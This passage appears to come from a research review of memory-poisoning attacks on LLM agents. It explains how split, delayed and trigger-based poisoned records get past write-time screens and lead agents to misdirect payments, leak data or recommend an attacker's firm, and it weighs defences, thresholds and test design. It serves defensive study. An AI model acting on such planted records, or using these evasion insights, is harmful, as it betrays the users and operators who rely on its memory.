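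On split attacks, the novelty filter did slightly better than the consistency check and the model judge. A filter that is weak on individual records can still stop most split attacks, because an attack that needs several records fails if the filter rejects any one of them. If an attack needs three fragments and the filter independently rejects each with a probability of 27%, all three get through in 0.73³, or about 39%, of cases. This would reduce corruption from 51.73% to about 20%, close to the novelty filter's actual result.

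Source weighting helps against split attacks for a similar reason, since it only has to push one fragment out of the top three results. A direct or delayed attack needs only one of those three results, and source weighting left corruption from those attacks almost unchanged.

A delayed rule may not contradict anything in memory. For example, if the agent has no record of who should receive the monthly report, the consistency check has little to compare the rule with. The model judge can assess what the rule would make the agent do, which probably explains why it had a lower corruption rate than either filter on delayed attacks.

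### Removing the poison and asking again

To find out whether the stored attack caused a bad answer, Gao and colleagues removed it from the retrieved records and ran the same task again. They left the model, its instructions and the other records unchanged. This analysis covers only cases in which the whole attack reached memory and the search returned it:

| Attack | Corrupted before removal (%) | Corrupted after removal (%) |
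|---|---|---|
| Direct | 37.39 | 1.06 |
| Split | 86.22 | 1.82 |
| Delayed | 53.92 | 2.99 |

The attack clearly caused nearly all of the corruption. Without the attack, most of the corrupted answers became correct rather than merely vague, in 95.7% of direct cases, 88.9% of split ones and 92.2% of delayed ones. The rates were slightly higher when the researchers deleted the attack from memory and let the search retrieve other records in its place.

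Split attacks were the most effective when the search returned every fragment. An attack with three fragments then fills all three search results, leaving no room for a true record. But the search often missed a fragment. Averaged over the write-time defences, 38.59% of split attacks reached memory but did not have all their fragments retrieved together.

The researchers also measured how much each fragment mattered. Let s be a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an answer matches the attacker's target. The effect of removing a record is

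effect = s(with the record) − s(without it)

and the interaction between two fragments i and j is

interaction = effect(i) + effect(j) − effect(i and j together)

If the attack needs both fragments, removing either one has the same effect as removing both, so the interaction is positive. If either fragment is enough by itself, removing just one does nothing, and the interaction is negative.

Removing both fragments lowered the score by 0.478 on average, and the interaction was 0.176, so the two separate effects add up to 0.654, or about 0.33 per fragment. Removing a single fragment had roughly two thirds of the effect of removing both, which helps explain why imperfect filters worked so well on split attacks.

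For delayed attacks, Gao and colleagues compared ordinary tasks with tasks that met the rule's condition. Removing the record lowered the score by 0.414 when the condition was met and by about 0.17 on ordinary tasks (a difference of 0.242), so the records were not completely dormant. Averaged over the write-time defences, 47.16% of delayed attacks got into memory, came back in a search and influenced the answer, compared with 25.79% of direct ones.

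The success of these attacks also depends on how the agent searches its memory. Gao and colleagues tested this separately, without defences, using the Mem0 memory system with GPT-5 and 500 stored records. Split attacks corrupted 40.72% of answers when the search combined word matching with embeddings, and 8.12% when it used embeddings alone. For delayed attacks, the rates were 49.72% and 32.34%. The main benchmark ranks records by shared words, so its results may overstate the danger to agents that search by embedding.

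An operator could use the same approach to repair a memory. *MemAudit* (2026) replays harmful events to find which stored records caused them. But someone has to notice the harm first, and the repairs become less effective when much of the memory is poisoned.

### A false claim spread over five documents

*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) tests split attacks on question-answering systems. For each question, the attacker writes five short paragraphs that support the same wrong answer. Some only make that answer seem more plausible, while others assume it or state it briefly. By default, about 80% of each paragraph is harmless, which leaves 19 to 29 words for the attack.

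The researchers ran the attack in 108 configurations, varying the dataset, the search method, the number of passages retrieved, the number of databases, how many of them were poisoned, and the model that wrote the answers. They then used a regression to estimate how much each choice changed the results.

Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of getting at least one poisoned passage by about 14 percentage points and the attack's success rate by about 8 points. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia et al., 2026), an earlier study of direct poisoning, found that the same change raised the chance of retrieving poison by only about 9 points. The biggest factor in that study was the search method. A search that follows links between documents lowered the chance of retrieving poison by 17 points, but by only 7 points when the claim was spread over five documents.

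Adding a second, clean database lowered the attack's success rate by about 8 percentage points. Poisoning that database as well raised the rate by 11 points, so it gave no protection once the attacker could reach it. These figures are changes between configurations, not overall success rates.

Pereira and colleagues also scored how visible the attack was in each document. Their measure labelled most of the divided material as normal, and far less of the direct poisoning. This is weaker evidence of stealth than it seems. The measure gives each sentence up to 100 points, mainly for stating the false answer, and then calculates

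document score = 0.45 × P + 0.35 × A + 0.20 × M

where P is the percentage of sentences with at least 70 points, A is the average sentence score and M is the highest one. A document counts as normal if it scores below 30.

Suppose a document has six sentences. One states the false answer and gets 80 points, the next gets 20 for reinforcing it, and the others get none. Then P is 16.7, A is 16.7 and M is 80, so the document scores about 29.3 and counts as normal, even though it states the false answer outright. The measure mainly reflects how small a part of each document the attack makes up, which the researchers had arranged. A screen that examined each sentence could still find the claim, but it would need some reason to think the claim was false.

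### Whether the blind spot is structural

Gao and colleagues argue that split and delayed attacks contain nothing harmful when they are stored, so a write-time screen must either admit them or block harmless information along with them.

Their own results for delayed attacks are evidence against this. The model judge reduced corruption by 75% on delayed attacks and by 73% on direct ones. More delayed attacks than direct ones still succeeded with the judge in place because delayed attacks were more effective to begin with. The rule about the financial report also contains its condition, the action and the outside address, so a screen can read all three before the commit.

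Some delayed attacks are harder to spot by reading the record. A separate paper with the same name, *MemPoison* (2026), describes an attack in which the search is meant to return the poisoned record only when a request contains a certain trigger, so the record itself needn't mention any condition. Other rules, such as which supplier to use during a strike, are readable but can't be verified from the text alone, like the false statements that Karunanidhi tested.

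The argument is stronger for split attacks, but it still depends on the content. In the API example, one fragment contains the attacker's address, so a screen that checked every new destination could stop the attack without seeing the other fragments. This wouldn't work if one record said that the company's preferred partner now handles emergency bookings and another said that ABC Travel Support is a preferred partner, because neither record changes the provider by itself.

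If the fragments all come from one web page, a screen that reads the whole page can consider them together before the agent stores them as separate records. If they come from different pages, the screen has to look at the agent's memory to do this.

A screen can still check the fragments together before the commit, because the others are already in memory when the last one arrives. It could retrieve the records most closely related to the new one and assess what the agent would do with all of them. Checking every combination would be impractical, since 500 records form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three. But the ten closest records form only 45 pairs, and fragments that the agent must retrieve for the same request are likely to be closely related.

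Neither research group tested a screen of this kind. Gao and colleagues gave the model judge a summary of the memory, but the judge still had its highest corruption rate on split attacks. A summary may leave out the details that make the new record dangerous. Even a full check would miss the attack if the last piece reached the agent during the later task without entering memory.

### What clean accuracy leaves out

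All but one of the defences in the table kept clean accuracy above 93%, which suggests that they rejected few useful records. But the clean runs didn't test whether the consistency check and the novelty filter would reject genuine updates, because those runs contained only the true opening records, which both filters admitted automatically.

A useless filter that admitted the opening records and rejected everything after them could also have passed this test, because it would have kept clean accuracy at the undefended level of about 94% and stopped every attack from entering memory.

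Gao and colleagues tested how such a filter would affect legitimate updates, using a control called RejectAll that refuses every update. They removed a necessary fact from the opening records and supplied it later as a legitimate update. RejectAll blocked every attack, and its corruption rate of 3.70% was lower than that of any defence in the table, but it answered only 2.20% of the tasks correctly after the update.

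The main results include no such test of the consistency check. Its formula suggests that it would reject many genuine changes of address, as in the worked example. The researchers also chose adjustable thresholds to try to keep 85% of harmless records in a separate calibration set. A screen that kept exactly 85% would reject 1,500 of 10,000 harmless records.

A defence that screens everything can also reject memories without lowering accuracy. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations with no attacks. One of them, a language model that checked memories at retrieval, withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. A reviewer examined 50 of the withheld memories and found a good reason to withhold only 2. Yet the defence caused no detectable loss of accuracy, probably because the remaining memories were usually enough to answer the question.

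Across three runs, a language model that screened each message before storage blocked only 9 of 2,250 messages, the same three each time. This is more encouraging for write-time screening. But the conversations came from LoCoMo, which has few conflicting claims, so they hardly tested whether the screen would accept a real change to information already in the agent's memory.

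## Admitting, holding or rejecting a record

A screen might find that a record names a new payee, comes from an unknown sender and contradicts nothing in memory. The system can then admit the record without conditions or, as in Louck's design, admit it with restrictions, so that the agent may mention it in an answer but can't base a payment on it. It can also hold the record outside searchable memory until the user or an independent source confirms it. Finally, it can reject the record.

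### When rejection pays

Let p be the probability that a record is poisoned, given everything the screen has found. Admitting the record has an expected cost of pH, where H is the average harm from such a record if it is poisoned. Rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, where L is the loss from refusing it if it is benign. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

pH > (1 − p)L

which is the same as

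p > L/(H + L)

Suppose storing a false restaurant preference does 4 euros' worth of harm, and rejecting a true one does 1 euro's worth because the user has to repeat it. For a change to a supplier's bank account, suppose storing a false one does 10,000 euros' worth of harm and rejecting a genuine one costs 50 euros in late fees and phone calls. The system should then reject the restaurant preference if p, the probability that the record is poisoned, is above 1/5, or 20%, and the bank account change if p is above 50/10,050, or about 0.5%. A record with a 2% chance of being poisoned should therefore go into memory if it states a restaurant preference, but not if it changes a bank account.

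The harm, H, has to be an average over all poisoned records, including those that never have any effect. If one in four false bank accounts leads to a lost payment of 40,000 euros, H is 10,000 euros.

Asking the user also has a cost, C. If he always answers correctly, holding the record is cheaper than both admitting and rejecting it when

C/H < p < 1 − C/L

If answering a question takes 2 euros' worth of the user's time, the system should ask about a bank account whenever p is between 0.02% and 96%. It should never ask about a restaurant preference, because the preference is worth less than the time the question takes.

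Users who see many such questions may start approving them without reading. If the user approves 10% of false bank accounts, holding costs 2 + 1,000p euros, and rejecting is cheaper when p exceeds about 4.6%. The system should then reject the most suspicious changes without asking.

Restricted use suits information that is more valuable for answering questions than for taking action. For example, an agent that stores an email's claim about new bank details can tell the user about the email but can't pay the new account. The restriction has to carry over to later summaries of the record, or the agent could remove it just by summarizing.

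### From a flag to a probability

A detector's score is not the same as p, even if it runs from 0 to 1. The probability also depends on how common poisoned records are. For a record that the screen has flagged,

p = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of all records that are poisoned, r is the screen's recall and f is its false positive rate. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 records, five of them poisoned, and the screen has a recall of 0.832:

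| False positive rate | Poisoned records flagged | Benign records flagged | Chance that a flagged record is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | about 4 | about 350 | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | about 4 | about 10 | 29% |

The rates are only illustrative and come from Karunanidhi's tests of the full Aegis screen. The recall was measured on indirect prompt injections, the 3.5% on the NotInject stress test, and the 0.1% on ordinary requests. A security team's agent might see a rate closer to 3.5%, because its legitimate notes are full of trigger words. If the five poisoned records were plain false statements, the screen would probably catch none of them, since it missed all 360 such statements in Karunanidhi's experiment.

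Aegis also rejected only 0.09% of the genuine conversations in LongMemEval, close to the lower rate. But these conversations had the internal label, so most of them probably skipped the language-model stage. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often Aegis would wrongly reject emails and web pages.

At the higher false positive rate, a flag raises p from 0.05% to 1.2%. This is well below the 20% threshold for restaurant preferences, so the system should admit a flagged restaurant preference. It should not admit a flagged bank account, for which the threshold is 0.5%.

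Attackers are also more likely to target bank accounts than restaurant preferences, so a single value of π for all records is misleading. Suppose 1% of the bank-account changes that arrive by email are false. Even if the screen finds nothing wrong with a change, the probability that it is false is

(0.01 × 0.168) / (0.01 × 0.168 + 0.99 × 0.965) ≈ 0.18%

This is below the rejection threshold but above the 0.02% at which asking the user becomes worthwhile, so the system should ask about every emailed change of bank account, including those that look harmless.

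### How existing memories change the harm

A false record does less harm if the agent has true records on the same subject. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested MINJA on an agent that answers questions about patients' health records. All staff share its memory, so an attacker with an ordinary account can affect other users' answers. The attacker tries to make the agent look up one patient's data under another patient's number.

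The researchers ran the attack with an empty memory and with six correct records already stored, two of them about the targeted patient. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62 | 52.94 |
| Six correct records | 3 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Six correct records | 5 | 20 | 13.33 |
| Six correct records | 10 | 38 | 27.27 |

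In the last two rows, the attacker sent four malicious queries instead of two, but this made almost no difference when the agent retrieved only three records. Retrieving more records made the poisoned ones more likely to reach the model.

The search ranked records by how few character changes would turn the stored text into the question. An ordinary question contains only the targeted patient's number, so correct records with just that number ranked above poisoned records with two patient numbers. A search that uses embeddings might rank them differently. The experiments also covered only one pair of patients and one question, with 50 wordings of the attack.

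Sunil and colleagues expect a real hospital system, with millions of records, to be much harder to poison. But the difficulty probably depends on the number of records about the same patient, and a new patient has none. A screen should therefore set a stricter threshold when the agent has few other records about the subject.

### Trust scores that left no useful threshold

The same researchers tested a defence that gives each candidate record a trust score from 0 to 1. The score reflects whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question, whether the answer is correct, and whether the text redirects one patient's number to another. An agent in real use wouldn't have the correct answers to compare with.

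With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate records that reached it, none of which scored above 0.4. This kept malicious records out of the memory but left it empty, much like the RejectAll control in *MemPoison*. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence rejected 69 of 151 records and gave the other 82, which it accepted, the maximum score of 1.0. Of the accepted records, 54 contained the attacker's instructions.

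Sunil and colleagues conclude that such defences need careful calibration of the threshold. But the 54 malicious records and 28 benign ones all had the same score, so no threshold could have separated them, and a second filter at retrieval would have let them all through. The researchers also suggest checking redirected patient numbers against a trusted database, which seems more promising because it would add evidence that the score lacks.

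### What a defence costs when nobody attacks

Bhowmik measured the loss from four defences on five LoCoMo conversations that contained no attacks. Each set-up answered 255 questions in each of three runs. The table compares each defence with an undefended agent. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Defence | When it runs | Items blocked (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Extra tokens (%) |
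|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases | Before storage | 0 | +0.7 | 0 |
| Source check | Before storage | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Model checks each message | Before storage | 0.4 | +4.7 | 1.5 |
| Model checks each memory | At retrieval | 2.2 | +0.6 | 3.0 |
| All four | Both | 0.4 before storage, 1.3 at retrieval | +4.7 | 4.5 |

None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy. But the margins of error ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 points, so the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. The source check could not have blocked anything, because LoCoMo doesn't record where messages came from and the program treated them all as the user's.

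Bhowmik does not count the 4.7-point gain as a benefit. Blocking one message changes what the agent extracts from later ones, so the two agents end up with different memories. Even the source check, which blocked nothing, appeared to raise accuracy on one conversation by 9 points.

An earlier version of the study reported that the check at retrieval lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but that version used a different model to answer the questions when the defence was on. When Bhowmik switched models without any defence, accuracy fell by 2.9 points, so most of the reported loss came from the change of model.

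False alarms can do much more harm in other settings. Bhowmik cites AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools, where a prompt-injection detector cut GPT-4o's performance on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. A lost tool result can stop a task completely, unlike most lost memories.

### Checking once or at every retrieval

In Bhowmik's tests, the check before storage required 750 judgements per run, one for each message. The check at retrieval required 2,550, because it covered ten memories for each question. The retrieval total would keep growing as users asked more questions, even if the agent stored nothing new.

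The check at retrieval also repeated its mistakes, withholding each rejected memory 2.4 times on average. It received only the short extracted text, without the question or the original message. In the review of 50 withheld memories, 26 were relevant to the question and harmless, and withholding them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in three cases. Bhowmik suggests giving the check the question and the original message, but this would use more tokens and has not been tested.

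One advantage of checking a record at retrieval is that the check can take into account what the agent is about to do. A write-time screen has to estimate the harm across every possible later task. A system could therefore admit uncertain records, restrict their use, and check them again before the agent takes a consequential action.

*Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) compares filtering facts when they are written to memory with filtering them at retrieval. The write-time gate scores each fact on its novelty and its source's reputation and reliability, and archives facts that score too low. On a synthetic set of 10 true facts and 40 false ones, the gate raised accuracy from 13.3% to 100%. In a similar test, a retrieval filter that used Claude Sonnet to judge each passage reached 93.8%.

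The difference was larger when there were eight false facts for every true one. These are the accuracy figures at that ratio:

| Facts | No filter (%) | Gate before storage (%) | Filter at retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic set, one run | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Wikipedia | 72.6 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| Recent research papers | 45.2 | 93.6 | 83.2 |
| Invented drug measurements | 32.0 | 96.6 | 80.2 |

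A filter at retrieval can choose only from what the search returns, so it has nothing true to choose if every result is false. The gate's advantage over this filter was smallest on Wikipedia, where the model's own knowledge helped it recognise false statements. The gate also needed fewer model calls. With eight passages per question, it needed only the call that produced the answer, while the retrieval filter needed nine.

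Zahn and Chana tested the gate against large numbers of distractors, not attackers who adapt to it. In the small synthetic set, true facts came from reputable sources and false ones from poor sources, so the source label alone gave 100% accuracy, compared with 58% for novelty alone. The gate also gives higher scores to facts unlike those already in memory, which would help an attacker with a false claim on a new subject.

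Accuracy in this test was still 100% even though the gate admitted two to four false facts along with the ten true ones.

### What to save at the commit

Some poisoned records will get past any screen, so the system needs enough information to find them later. At the commit, it should save:

- the record's exact text and a unique identifier
- the source's address, the time, and a copy of what the agent received
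- the provenance label and the name of the program that wrote the record
- the identifiers of all records and documents the agent used to write it
- the screen's version, findings and decision, and any confirmation by the user
- the identifier of any record that the new one replaced

An attacker can edit a web page after the agent has read it, so without the copy, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the page contained hidden text.

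Karunanidhi saved the identifier of every false record he planted, which let him restore the memory to its exact clean state between tests. He knew which records were false, but an operator usually has to work backwards from a bad result. If an agent recommends ABC Travel Support, the operator can find the record behind the recommendation, the page it came from, and every other record from that page.

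The operator then has to follow the links forward to the records derived from the false one. Suppose the agent used the false record in a session summary, then used the summary to write a travel checklist. Deleting only the false record would leave the firm's name in the other two. Deleting all three could remove a genuine hotel booking from the summary, so it would be better to rewrite the summary and checklist without the false record.

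Keeping older versions of a record helps with this repair. Zahn and Chana tested 50 facts with three versions each. A system that archived the old versions answered every question about earlier values, while one that overwrote them answered none. If a false record has replaced the name of the real travel firm, an operator who has the old version can restore the name.

### Tracing an action back to a record

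An investigation may start with an action, such as an email to an outside address. According to *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026), tracing the action back to a memory depends on whether the agent's log shows the retrieval. Some agents call a tool to read memory, which leaves an entry in the log. In others, the surrounding program inserts memories into the context automatically, so the retrieval doesn't appear in a log of the agent's tool calls.

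Leong tested agents with a poisoned rule telling them to send information to an outsider. When the agent could get the outsider's address only through a memory tool, the log showed a memory read before the outgoing message in all 289 successful attacks. In a version of MINJA on GPT-4.1, the log showed this read in all 80 successful attacks when the agent used a memory tool, but in none of the 141 when the program inserted the memory automatically. The program should therefore log each automatic retrieval as a separate event, including the identifiers of the records it returned.

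This trace is useful for investigations but unreliable as an alarm. Between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions produced the same pattern, because agents often read memory before sending a legitimate message. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be correct. In another test, a rule that checked for outside recipients flagged all 129 legitimate external emails, and combining it with the trace still flagged 45%. Leong has withdrawn an earlier recommendation to use the trace as a first filter.

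### Weakening suspicious records

If nobody has noticed any harm, an operator has no action to trace. DREAM, the repair method in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, looks for suspicious records throughout the memory and gradually lowers their search ranking without deleting them. It gives each record a weight w from 0 to 1 and ranks it by

score = w × cos(q, m)

To find suspicious records, DREAM adds small random changes to each embedding. It measures how similar the result is to the original and whether it stays closer to the original than to the centre of the memory. A record that does unusually badly on these measures gets a higher suspicion score s, and its weight falls:

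new w = old w × exp(−λ)

λ = λ₀(1 + ks)(1 − c)

Here λ₀ is the basic rate of decay, k controls the effect of suspicion, and c reflects how useful and reliable the record has been in earlier tasks. With λ₀ = 0.4, k = 10, s = 0.5 and c = 0, one cycle reduces a weight of 1 to about 0.09. If c is 0.5 instead, the weight falls only to 0.30. A poisoned record could therefore keep more of its influence if the system had counted it as useful before anyone noticed the harm.

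On a health-record agent running GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM reduced AgentPoison's success rate from 100% to 2.14% and MINJA's from 90.71% to 1.60%. Accuracy on harmless questions rose from about 70% to 85% in the AgentPoison test and to 77% in the MINJA test. DREAM took 178 seconds and used 46,484 tokens for ten questions, while A-MemGuard took about 380 seconds and used 74,666 tokens.

These results may not extend to plain false statements. If all embeddings have length 1, random changes of the same strength turn each one by about the same angle, whether the record is true or false. Comparing records with the centre of the memory could still reveal those in unusual positions, but a false hotel limit has nearly the same embedding as the true one. DREAM leaves the text in memory. This lets an operator reverse a mistake, but another program might still read the poisoned record.

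### What a fair test needs

A fair test must let the attacker adapt to the defence. Karunanidhi did not test adaptive attacks, so he treats the measured damage as a minimum and the defences' results as a maximum. A stronger test would give the attacker the screen's rules and allow many versions of each record, up to a stated limit.

The test also needs genuine updates that look like the attacks. For every false change of bank account, it could include a true one with similar wording, and some of the true ones should arrive through untrusted channels. Karunanidhi's higher trust weight seemed to work until he labelled the true evidence as untrusted. The extra tests that revealed this cost $11.22 in model fees. The results should give separate counts of genuine updates rejected, restricted and held, because a short delay is less harmful than a permanent loss.

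The agent should then continue through later sessions, including some that meet the conditions that activate dormant records. It should keep writing summaries so researchers can see whether the poison spreads and whether it returns after they delete the first record.

Evaluations should report separate rates for storage, retrieval and harm, so that a defender can tell which stage stopped an attack. Sunil and colleagues report an "injection success rate", but they describe injection sometimes as entering memory and sometimes as entering the model's context. With six correct records in memory, this rate was 26.67% for GPT-4o-mini and 99.95% for Llama, yet few or no attacks succeeded on either model.

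The number of cases limits what a perfect result can prove. If a screen makes no errors in n independent cases, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its error rate, using the method in Leong's study, is

3.84/(n + 3.84)

If a screen catches all 35 attacks in a test, that supports a claim that it misses fewer than 10% of attacks. To support a false positive rate below 0.1%, the screen would have to pass about 3,800 harmless records without a false alarm. Rewordings of the same record don't count as independent cases. Leong found that one set of 36 supposedly different attack scenarios contained only 12 distinct poisoned texts.
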